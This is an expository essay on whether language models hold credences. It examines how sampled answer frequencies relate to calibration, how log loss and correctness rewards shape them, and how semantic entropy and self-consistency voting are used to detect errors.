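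Calibration doesn't measure a model's own credence. Someone who is certain of every answer in a quiz but gets only three quarters of them right has a credence of 1 in each answer, even though we should give those answers 75% confidence. Similarly, a temperature of 3.3 may turn a model's probabilities into better forecasts for us without showing how confident the model was. Overconfidence at temperature 1 is therefore not evidence against using that temperature to measure credence, since an accurate measure of an overconfident model's credences would show overconfidence. But Keeling and Street's reason for using temperature 1, that the model's probabilities are estimates learned by correcting prediction errors, doesn't apply to the chatbot.

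Researchers who count answers from several leading models have to accept the provider's temperature and truncation settings. GPT-5.4 allows custom values only with reasoning switched off, and GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, has no option to turn reasoning off. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom values, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page.

### The missing mechanism

Suppose we run a base model at temperature 1 without truncation, and it answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" the rest. Keeling and Street would still hesitate to call that 60% a credence, because nobody has described a mechanism that makes credences show up reliably in answer frequencies.

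Inferring a model's credence from its answer frequencies takes two steps. The first is from the frequencies to the output probabilities. Answers are sampled from those probabilities, so with enough runs the frequencies will match them as closely as we like. The second step, from the output probabilities to the credence, is harder to justify, because we need a reason to think that a model that is 60% confident in a proposition would give "yes" a probability of 60%.

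People generally don't vary their answers in proportion to their confidence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Ladoga is deeper, who had to answer "yes" or "no" and wanted to be right, would say "yes" every time we asked, because "yes" is more likely to be right. If a model answered like that, 100 "yes" answers could come from any credence above 0.5. The frequency of "yes" equals the model's credence only if the model *matches* its answers to its confidence, for example by saying "yes" 60% of the time when its credence is 0.6.

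A model could also fall in between. It could have a credence of 0.6 and, because of its training, favour the likelier answer just enough to say "yes" 69% of the time. This is mathematically the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, except that the sharpening is in the weights, so sampling at temperature 1 doesn't undo it. The counts would look the same as those of a model with a credence of 0.69 whose answer frequencies match its credence. To tell the two apart, we need evidence beyond the answers to this question, such as what the model does when something depends on the depth of the lakes.

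Asking the model for a number doesn't solve the problem, because the number also varies between runs. Keeling and Street imagine asking a model a hundred times how confident it is about Fincher. If it says 95% most often and nearly always something between 93% and 97%, they find it plausible that its credence is around 95%, as it would be for a person who gave those replies. But this is still an inference from a distribution of answers to a credence, and it also needs a mechanism.

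Keeling and Street accept that someone may yet identify the mechanism. The most promising candidate is training, since some scoring methods reward a network for giving probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true. That could explain why the frequencies track the truth, though they might still not express a belief.

### Whether there is a credence to measure

Keeling and Street call the complaint about mechanisms their *epistemic* claim, which is that the usual methods may not detect credences even if models have them. They also make a *semantic* claim about what researchers mean, and a *metaphysical* claim about whether such credences exist.

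According to the semantic claim, researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. They speak of its confidence about films and lakes, whereas shorthand for token probabilities would cover only its confidence that one token follows another. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, and there is at least one in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, where Jessica (2026) reconstructs a seminar exchange from memory. When a listener objects to the word "beliefs", the speaker replies that beliefs help to infer which scoring rule fits a model's reports and decisions. Used this way, a belief is part of a measuring procedure, and researchers needn't ask what the model really thinks.

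The metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. Keeling and Street distinguish a behaviourist view, on which a credence is a number we can derive from a consistent pattern of choices, from a mentalist view, on which it is a real state that helps cause those choices. They think researchers must mean credence in the mentalist sense, because a behaviourist would offer choices as evidence, and researchers mostly offered models' reports and answer frequencies. Researchers have since begun to study choices too. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* uses diagnosis problems to test whether the probabilities that models report fit the choices they make, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that an underlying degree of belief could explain how models' choices varied, even in weaker models.

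The best argument for the mentalist kind of credence is that it would explain what models can do. A model that moves through a simulated building by typing "left" and "right", and then describes the layout correctly, plausibly has internal states that represent the building with more or less confidence. Keeling and Street reply that a good enough grasp of statistical patterns in language might also explain this. They give more weight to experiments with *probes*, small separate networks that read a model's internal activity and predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. These experiments show that the model contains information about truth, but not that the information works as a belief or comes in degrees.

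Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An answer frequency might be accurate and coherent, but it can't meet the use condition, because the model doesn't use the results of a hundred separate runs when it answers. At most, the frequency is a sign of an internal state that guides the model's answers.

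### Whether the states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different doubt, which would remain even if a model clearly represented the world. They first point out that being able to learn from a model doesn't show that the model knows anything, since we can also learn which animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, and the snow doesn't know anything. This weakens the quick argument that a model has beliefs because it knows, for example, that Paris is the capital of France, and whatever knows something also believes it.

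Their own argument for calling base models arational is that falsehood is a defect in a belief, but not in a state whose function is to predict text. Someone who merely imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake either. The argument holds even if the network builds an internal model of lakes and rivers to predict better, because a false but simpler picture of the world that led to equally good predictions would fulfill its function. By this argument, base models have no beliefs, so a 60/40 split in a base model's answers can be neither an uncertain belief nor a contradictory one.

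The argument may prove too much, because it would also imply that humans lack beliefs. Natural selection favoured brains that helped humans survive and reproduce, and it would have favoured a false picture of the world just as much if that picture had served those ends equally well. We still say that people have beliefs, presumably because parts of the brain contribute to survival by tracking the truth. One could likewise say that a network has beliefs about lake depths if its representation of them improves its predictions by being right.

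Hofweber and colleagues think training for truthfulness can change this, because when human raters reward truthful answers, the states behind those answers acquire truth as part of their purpose. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might have the same effect, as might training on text that developers selected because it was true, but not on text that merely happens to be true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they believe is true. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's main claim in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) is that if language models think at all, they probably do so by association, without being subject to norms of rationality. This claim includes no exception for tuned models.

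If a model does aim at truth, Hofweber and colleagues can explain why its credences should obey the rules of probability. They use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce about the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.60 that Ladoga is deeper and 0.65 that it isn't. It scores 0.58 if Ladoga is deeper and 0.48 if not. Credences of 0.475 and 0.525, which add up to 1, would score 0.55 and 0.45, so they are closer to the truth either way. Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences, meaning one that breaks the rules of probability, has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case.

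A chatbot's inconsistencies are hard to interpret because it has been through both kinds of training. It might be failing to aim at the truth, or still reproducing the contradictions in the text it first learned from. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues ran a companion experiment, training a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

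Both base models and chatbots therefore pose a problem for anyone inferring degrees of belief from answer frequencies. A base model's probabilities at temperature 1 are learned estimates, but if Hofweber and colleagues are right, they are estimates about text rather than the world. A chatbot is more likely to have beliefs about the world, but there is less reason to expect the frequency of its "yes" answers to match its confidence.

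## Why answer frequencies can track the truth, and how training changes this

One could object that a 60/40 split between "yes" and "no" can't express a credence of 0.6 that Ladoga is deeper, because a person with that credence would do best to answer "yes" every time.

The objection assumes that the goal in answering is to be right as often as possible. Whether that holds for a language model depends on its training objective.

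### Two ways to score an answer

Training on many other questions shapes a network's answer to any one question. Suppose a network's training text contains many lake comparisons that the network can't yet tell apart from the question about Ladoga, and that "yes" is the right answer to a fraction q of them. The network therefore gives them all the same probability p of "yes".

Developers train base models with *log loss*. The penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually came next. Over the group of lake questions, the average penalty is

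log loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest where q ÷ p = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p), which is true only when p = q. If "yes" is right 60% of the time (q = 0.6), the loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 0.98 at p = 0.9. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, because the network then gives almost no probability to the right answer on the 40% of questions where "no" is right.

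Now suppose that developers instead let the model answer, and give it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

expected reward = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

This expected reward is linear in p, so whenever q is above 0.5, it increases until p = 1. With q = 0.6, a model that says "yes" 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always says "yes" gets 0.60. The same evidence therefore leads to a 60/40 split under log loss and to the same answer every time under a reward for correct answers.

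*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how strongly each question pulls on the model under the two objectives. Both raise the probability of right answers, but log loss weights each question by 1 divided by the model's current probability of answering it correctly. At p = 0.9, the questions whose answer is "yes" pull p up with a strength of 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, while those whose answer is "no" pull it down with a strength of 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. So p falls until the two pulls balance at 0.6. Under the correctness reward, the pulls are 0.6 and 0.4 whatever p is, so p rises until the model always answers "yes".

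Log loss is a *strictly proper* scoring rule. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines a rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is also strictly proper, but the correctness reward is not.

This answers the objection for base models. Training fits a base model's probabilities as forecasts, and running the model samples an answer from them. Neither step picks the more likely answer in order to be right. But the derivation only shows where the loss is lowest. It doesn't show that real networks reach that minimum, or that what holds for single tokens also holds for whole answers, which a model can word in many ways.

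### From tokens to meanings

Single tokens behave roughly as the derivation predicts. In multiple-choice tests, where one token is the whole answer, base models are often well calibrated, and training on human feedback often makes them less so. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) for these findings.

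Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether this extends to free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question and applied a *collapsing function*, which sorts each answer into a *semantic class*, a group of answers with the same meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to one class. The *vote share* is the fraction of samples in the most common class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the vote share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other share. This definition does not depend on how the remaining samples are divided, so we can learn little from it about rare answers.

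Pretraining does not use semantic classes, so it is surprising that models should be calibrated about them. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts with a miscalibrated model. Suppose a model has a vote share of 70% on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. A simple correction is to multiply the probability of every text in the most common class by about 0.64 on those questions, then rescale so that all probabilities add up to 1. This lowers the vote share to 60% and reduces the average loss by about 0.02.

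They prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given collapsing function exactly when no repair of this kind, one that depends only on the vote share, can lower its loss. They call the absence of such a repair *local loss optimality*. The theorem holds for any way of sorting answers into classes, sensible or not, so predicting which kinds of calibration will actually appear requires a further condition.

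The next step is to conjecture that a well-trained base model has already learned any repair that it could easily learn. This is a weaker assumption than that the model is as good as possible. A theorem by Błasiok and colleagues lends the conjecture some support. Roughly, if small networks can express a set of repairs, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a model that none of those repairs would improve.

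When is a repair easy to learn? A model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the repair over its tokens. In the example, it would have to make

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × (1 − g + 0.64g)

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the most common class if that token comes next. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, the model has to start adjusting at the first word, and it can do so only if it contains information about where each first word is likely to lead. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the repaired probabilities if it had these values of g. But this shows only that a network could represent the repair. That training would find it is again a conjecture.

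According to the theory, a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer. This prediction should be easy for a question about the capital of France and hard for a word problem that takes a page of working.

### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (facts chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt included five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the mathematics, with a chain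 of thought. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. They compared mathematical answers by matching text and used another language model to group the rest by meaning.

Nearly all base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated. Their calibration was similar whether they answered in a word or a sentence, which suggests that it applies to the meaning of an answer more than to its wording. Models with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one if its answers vary more on the questions it more often gets wrong.

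Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically because their vote shares were too high. The most informative comparison was between Mistral 7B, a base model, and two of its descendants. Developers had trained the first on written examples of good responses, with log loss, and had then trained the second on pairs of responses, to favour the one that people or a stand-in for them preferred. The base model and the first descendant were better calibrated, while the second was significantly miscalibrated. So teaching a model to follow instructions need not destroy calibration. The damage appeared when the training stopped using a proper scoring rule, as we would expect from the theory, although this is only one family of models.

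Nakkiran and colleagues have changed the wording of their paper's main claim. In 2025, they attributed the damage to instruction tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward). In their abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison fits the earlier wording better in one respect, because training on examples is also a form of instruction tuning and did much less harm.

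Chains of thought made even base models miscalibrated in mathematics and, unexpectedly, the models were underconfident. Suppose a model works through a word problem 50 times and gets 42 in 25 of the runs, while arithmetic slips scatter the other 25 over a dozen different numbers. The vote share of 42 is only 50%, but 42 is very likely to be right. This happened on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right even though its share of the votes was low. A better calibrated model would give 42 a larger share. But to learn to do that, the network would have to predict before reasoning that most of its chains will end at 42, and if it could do that, it would hardly need the chains.

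In the lake example, if a base model reasons before it answers, the forty denials might be slips in reasoning that usually leads to the opposite answer. The most common answer could then deserve far more than 60% confidence. Post-trained models that reason aren't consistently overconfident or underconfident. In the same experiments, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems.

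Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about self-prediction directly. They used a technique called LoRA to add a small set of new weights to each of five sizes of the base model Qwen2.5. They trained these weights to predict, from the question alone and without working through the reasoning, how often the original model would give each final answer. The original model tended to be well calibrated where these predictions were accurate and less well calibrated where they weren't. The test can therefore predict a model's calibration without using the correct answers. It covered only one model family and one dataset, GSM8K, so the result is promising but not settled.

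### What a reward for correct answers does

The derivation implies that a correctness reward will turn split answers into unanimous ones. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) provide something close to a direct test. They trained two small chatbots to reason about mathematics. Some versions got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while others got the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer after reasoning.

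Models trained with the correctness reward and the logarithmic reward did about equally well when the researchers took the most likely token at each step. On a set of competition problems, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 3B, scored 55.9% with the correctness reward and 56.8% with the logarithmic one. When the researchers sampled at temperature 1, the version trained with the correctness reward scored 55.4%, but the version trained with the logarithmic reward fell to 44.2%.

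That gap arises because matching answers to evidence lowers accuracy, just as it reduces 0.60 to 0.52 in the lake example. The version trained for correctness lost almost no accuracy from sampling, as we would expect if it put nearly all its probability on one answer. The version with the logarithmic reward kept some probability on other plausible answers, so it was wrong more often when sampled, but it also gave the right answer much more probability when its top answer was wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe such models as avoiding being *confidently* wrong. Their main measure of this, perplexity, also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't establish calibration by itself.

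GRPO is the most common method of reward training in this research. It samples a group of answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that did better than the group's average. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that models became more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. One reason it offers is that GRPO gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, so it also reinforces steps that didn't contribute to the success. Another is that GRPO's limits on the size of each change favour increases in probability over decreases.

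Training can concentrate a model's answers on one kind even when correctness doesn't in principle favour that kind. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) started with a model that wrote its solutions to mathematics problems about equally often in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French, and rewarded it only for correct results. On GSM8K it came to write mostly in Chinese, and on a harder benchmark mostly in Spanish. The model may have solved more problems in some languages than in others, but that seems unlikely to explain why the dominant language differed between the two benchmarks. When a model's answers all agree after this kind of training, the agreement may therefore be an accident of the training run.

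Post-trained models do still give split answers, however. One reason is that developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best compromise between reward and penalty in the lake example is

new odds of "yes" = old odds × exp((2q − 1) ÷ β)

Suppose the base model was calibrated, so that its old odds matched the evidence. With q = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 92/8. Working backwards, a 60/40 split in the chatbot would come from a base model that was almost undecided, at about 52/48. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and outsiders seldom know β, so we can't use the formula to correct a chatbot's counts. But it shows how a chatbot could still give split answers after training, in proportions that greatly overstate the evidence.

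Evidence is mixed on how well agreement between runs still indicates accuracy in post-trained models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve of its comparisons, but none exceeded 0.6. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had more encouraging results. Across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, answers with more agreement were more often right. These findings are compatible because agreement can indicate which answers are more reliable without indicating how reliable they are. *Binary Agreement* also warns that agreement is not a probability of being right.

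### Rewards that preserve calibration

Training by reward doesn't have to remove splits in a model's answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a small change that makes the correctness reward behave like a proper scoring rule. After the model samples an answer, the developer subtracts the probability the model gave that answer from the usual reward of 1 or 0. Suppose "yes" is right 60% of the time and the model says it with probability 0.9. A "yes" then earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average, while a "no" earns 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. Training therefore makes "no" more likely until the model says "yes" with probability 0.6, when both answers earn zero on average and training stops shifting the probabilities on average.

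*SanSi* (2026) used a reward of this kind to train a model that chooses among given options, and compared this with ordinary training on the right answers. Over three training runs, the two methods differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point. The reward gave a lower calibration error in every run, though only slightly lower in one. It is easy to apply to this kind of model because the model computes a probability for each option directly. For a chatbot that reasons before answering, a developer would have to estimate the probability of a final answer from repeated samples.

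Kulkarni and colleagues estimate frequencies from groups of samples in order to match a target distribution chosen in advance. They reward kinds of answer that appear less often than the target requires. When the target was an equal share for each of the five languages, the trained models matched it closely. Across their mathematics and programming tasks, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than when only correctness was rewarded. A developer could presumably use the same method to make a chatbot say "yes" to the lake question in 60% of runs, and that frequency would reflect the developer's target, whatever the evidence about lakes.

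Another approach trains the model to give the same answer every time and state how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces a method in which the model gives an answer and a *stated probability* that the answer is right. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) explain and extend this method in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the squared error of the stated probability. If an answer is right with probability a, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a, which gives a². When "yes" has a 60% chance of being right, "yes, 60%" therefore has an expected reward of 0.36, and "no, 40%" has one of 0.16. A model that learned this perfectly would say "yes" in all hundred runs and add each time that it was 60% sure.

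The reward should also depend on correctness, because a model scored only on its stated probability could give an absurd answer, say that it was 0% likely to be right, and get a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that training on a proper score alone may improve calibration at the expense of accuracy, and it works out which rewards encourage both. It also discusses schemes that give nothing for declining to answer and penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model with q = 0.6 should decline every time.

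If a model learned each of these objectives perfectly, the same evidence would produce very different sets of answers:

| What training scores | A hundred answers when "yes" is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 60 "yes", 40 "no" |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 100 "yes" |
| 1 or 0, minus the model's probability for the answer it gave | 60 "yes", 40 "no" |
| 1 or 0, minus the squared error of a stated probability | 100 "yes, 60% sure" |
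| 1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for declining | 100 refusals |

Puri and colleagues train a model to list several answers in a single reply. Given a patient who coughs up blood and has a fever, one of their models lists tuberculosis at 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. They argue that repeated sampling is a poor substitute because training has taught the model to commit to one answer. On a set of medical cases, however, the first answer on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained with the plain correctness reward to give one diagnosis.

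### Is this the missing mechanism?

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues supplies part of the link between credences and answer frequencies that Keeling and Street found missing. It explains why, when a base model answers without reasoning, the frequencies should accurately indicate how likely the model is to be right. A mismatch would have increased the network's loss in training.

But calibration is a property of many questions taken together. Suppose a model has a vote share of 60% on each of a hundred questions about lakes and a hundred about rivers. If it is right on 80 of the lake questions and 40 of the river questions, it is right on 60% overall and therefore calibrated, even though 60% is too low for lakes and too high for rivers. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to predict that a base model will be calibrated separately on groups like these if it can easily recognise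 which group a question belongs to. Calibration can't be tested on a single question, because the answer is either right or wrong, and no experiment could show that 60% was the correct confidence for Ladoga alone.

Imitation is a more serious difficulty. Imagine a set of questions on which the people who wrote the training text disagree 60/40, and suppose that the majority is right on 60% of those questions. A network that had only learned what share of writers say "yes" would be perfectly calibrated. It would have a good estimate of how people talk about lakes, which needn't be a degree of belief about their depth. (If 60% of writers were right about *every* question, the most common answer would always be right, and the same imitation would make the model underconfident.)

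Answer frequencies can fail to track the truth when most writers are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, because its correct answers don't follow the pattern of the training text. If nine writers in ten repeat a myth, a model that forecasts text well may repeat it nine times in ten, and so appear to have 90% credence in something false. This supports the view of Hofweber and colleagues that a base model's states aim at text and match the world only as far as the text does.

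Human beliefs also depend on testimony. Someone who has never measured a lake may be 60% confident that Ladoga is deeper because that is roughly how opinion divides among the people they have heard. We would still call this a credence, because the person uses it to judge other things about the lakes. The self-prediction that the theory requires is a forecast of the model's own words. A network could use that forecast only to choose those words, and its calibration on the original question would look the same as if it also used the forecast for other judgments.

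## Semantic entropy and self-consistency

Many researchers sample a model's answers to find out which ones to trust, and they mostly use two methods. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, and researchers treat a wide spread as a warning. *Self-consistency* samples several chains of thought and keeps the answer they reach most often. Both methods work, but they could work just as well if the model had no beliefs at all, so their success doesn't show that a split in the answers expresses doubt.

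### Entropy over meanings

A model that words the same answer in several ways isn't uncertain in any way that matters, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They therefore compute entropy over semantic classes, in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, usually about ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
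3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −(the sum over groups of P(group) × ln P(group))

A second language model judges entailment. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The judge's input also includes the question, because an answer like "Paris" entails nothing without it. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand to check their judge, and it was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on the other.

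The third step needs token probabilities, which some providers hide. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also describes a discrete version, which uses the share of samples in each group instead and performed about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who directed *Fight Club*, and gets ten differently worded answers. Six name Fincher, three Coppola and one Tarantino. The discrete semantic entropy is

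−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. If we ignored meaning and counted each of the ten texts separately, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. It would also be 2.30 if all ten answers named Fincher in different words, but the semantic entropy would then be zero. For the 60/40 split on the lake question, semantic entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two possible answers.

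Answers can fall into different groups without contradicting each other. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes said "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the algorithm put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. High semantic entropy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's answers are incompatible.

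### How well the spread predicts errors

Researchers usually test such measures with a score called AUROC. For semantic entropy, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 8,000 from CoQA, where the model reads a paragraph and answers questions about it. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. For the largest model, it did better than entropy over exact texts, than a measure of how many words the answers shared, and than asking the model whether its answer was true. On TriviaQA, the model averaged 1.89 distinct answers to questions it got right and 3.89 to questions it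 got wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Their five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions, because with the passages the models made too few errors to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

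| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact texts | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

They also tested longer texts, using 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might discuss the person's family instead of their profession. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

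Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to find what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily with details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know." A more cautious description is that a model's probabilities contain information about its errors that no single answer reveals.

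The best settings for detecting errors also needn't be the best for measuring credences. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest scores at a temperature of 0.5, where the answers were varied enough to be informative but still fairly accurate. Keeling and Street's argument supports using a temperature of 1.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests broadly confirm that semantic entropy is useful, but show that its performance depends on the task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), it scored 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.80 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 14B, close to the 2024 figures. The scores fell to 0.79, 0.71 and 0.71 when the researchers added ambiguous questions and questions with several acceptable answers. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.61 on another for a small Llama model that reasoned before answering. In *OpenHalDet*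 (2026), Li, Fang and colleagues compared 16 ways of detecting errors on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness varied with both the task and the model.

The early results might have depended on how the researchers graded answers. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that many detection methods look much worse when a language model judges correctness, which agrees with human judgment better than ROUGE does. One method's score dropped by more than 30%. Semantic entropy's score changed less than the others.

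Ten samples are too few to measure the entropy itself accurately. A model that splits 90/10 gives ten identical answers about 35% of the time, and its estimated entropy is then 0 instead of 0.33. On average, the estimate is too low because it leaves out answers that did not appear. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of insects from a small catch, and *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) applies ecologists' corrections to language models. One correction uses the number of answers that appeared only once. In the *Fight Club* example, Tarantino appeared once in ten samples, so the estimated chance that the next answer will name someone new is 10%. Allowing for this raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to about 1.06.

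In McCabe and Huang's tests on five models and six datasets, most of these corrected estimates detected wrong answers better than ordinary semantic entropy. The best method estimated roughly how many different meanings the model could produce, rather than entropy. So the most accurate description of the answer distribution isn't necessarily the best predictor of errors.

In long answers, semantic entropy is less sensitive to errors that follow from earlier ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured it on false claims by four Qwen3 models and found it 28–34% lower for claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a series of false claims. We would expect this if a model continues from whatever it has already written. For example, once a biography has named the wrong university, the model may name the same wrong professor quite consistently.

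### Voting over chains of thought

We can use semantic entropy to detect an answer that may be wrong, but not to find a better one. Self-consistency, described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), supplies a better answer by sampling several chains of thought, discarding the reasoning, and taking the most common final answer.

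One example is a word problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. When Google's PaLM model took the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains of reasoning reached the right answer, 25, in different ways.

Voting over 40 sampled chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. In most cases, five or ten chains produced most of the gain.

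Voting can give a different answer from running the model at temperature zero. In the earlier example about the lakes, where most chains started with glaciers, the model always answers "no" at temperature zero. A vote over many chains gives "yes", because 60% of all chains end in "yes".

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct reasoning chains, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where mistaken chains end in many different numbers. But a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken chains agree. If only 40% of chains are right, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

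Sampled chains can also agree on an answer while giving different or incorrect reasons. Asked whether Albany in Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM answered "yes" at temperature zero. Two sampled chains correctly answered "no" by comparing it with Albany in New York. The vote counts both chains as successes, although Wang and colleagues note that the population figures in them were not exactly right.

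The vote share can also serve as a measure of confidence. On GSM8K, the majority answer was correct more often when its share was larger, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a low share can indicate that the model is uncertain. But the share can differ from the probability that the answer is correct, and it is often too low for base models reasoning about mathematics.

The probabilities of individual chains were much less informative. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's probability for that chain, adjusted for length, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes. The model gave nearly the same probability to good and bad solutions. So the evidence that an answer was right came from comparing chains across separate runs of the model.

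### What the methods assume

Semantic entropy treats variation in the meaning of a model's sampled answers as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. McCabe and Huang state this assumption cautiously, saying that a model *may* be more uncertain about a question when its answers vary more in meaning. Self-consistency takes a majority vote among the sampled answers and treats the minority answers as failed attempts to reach the majority answer.

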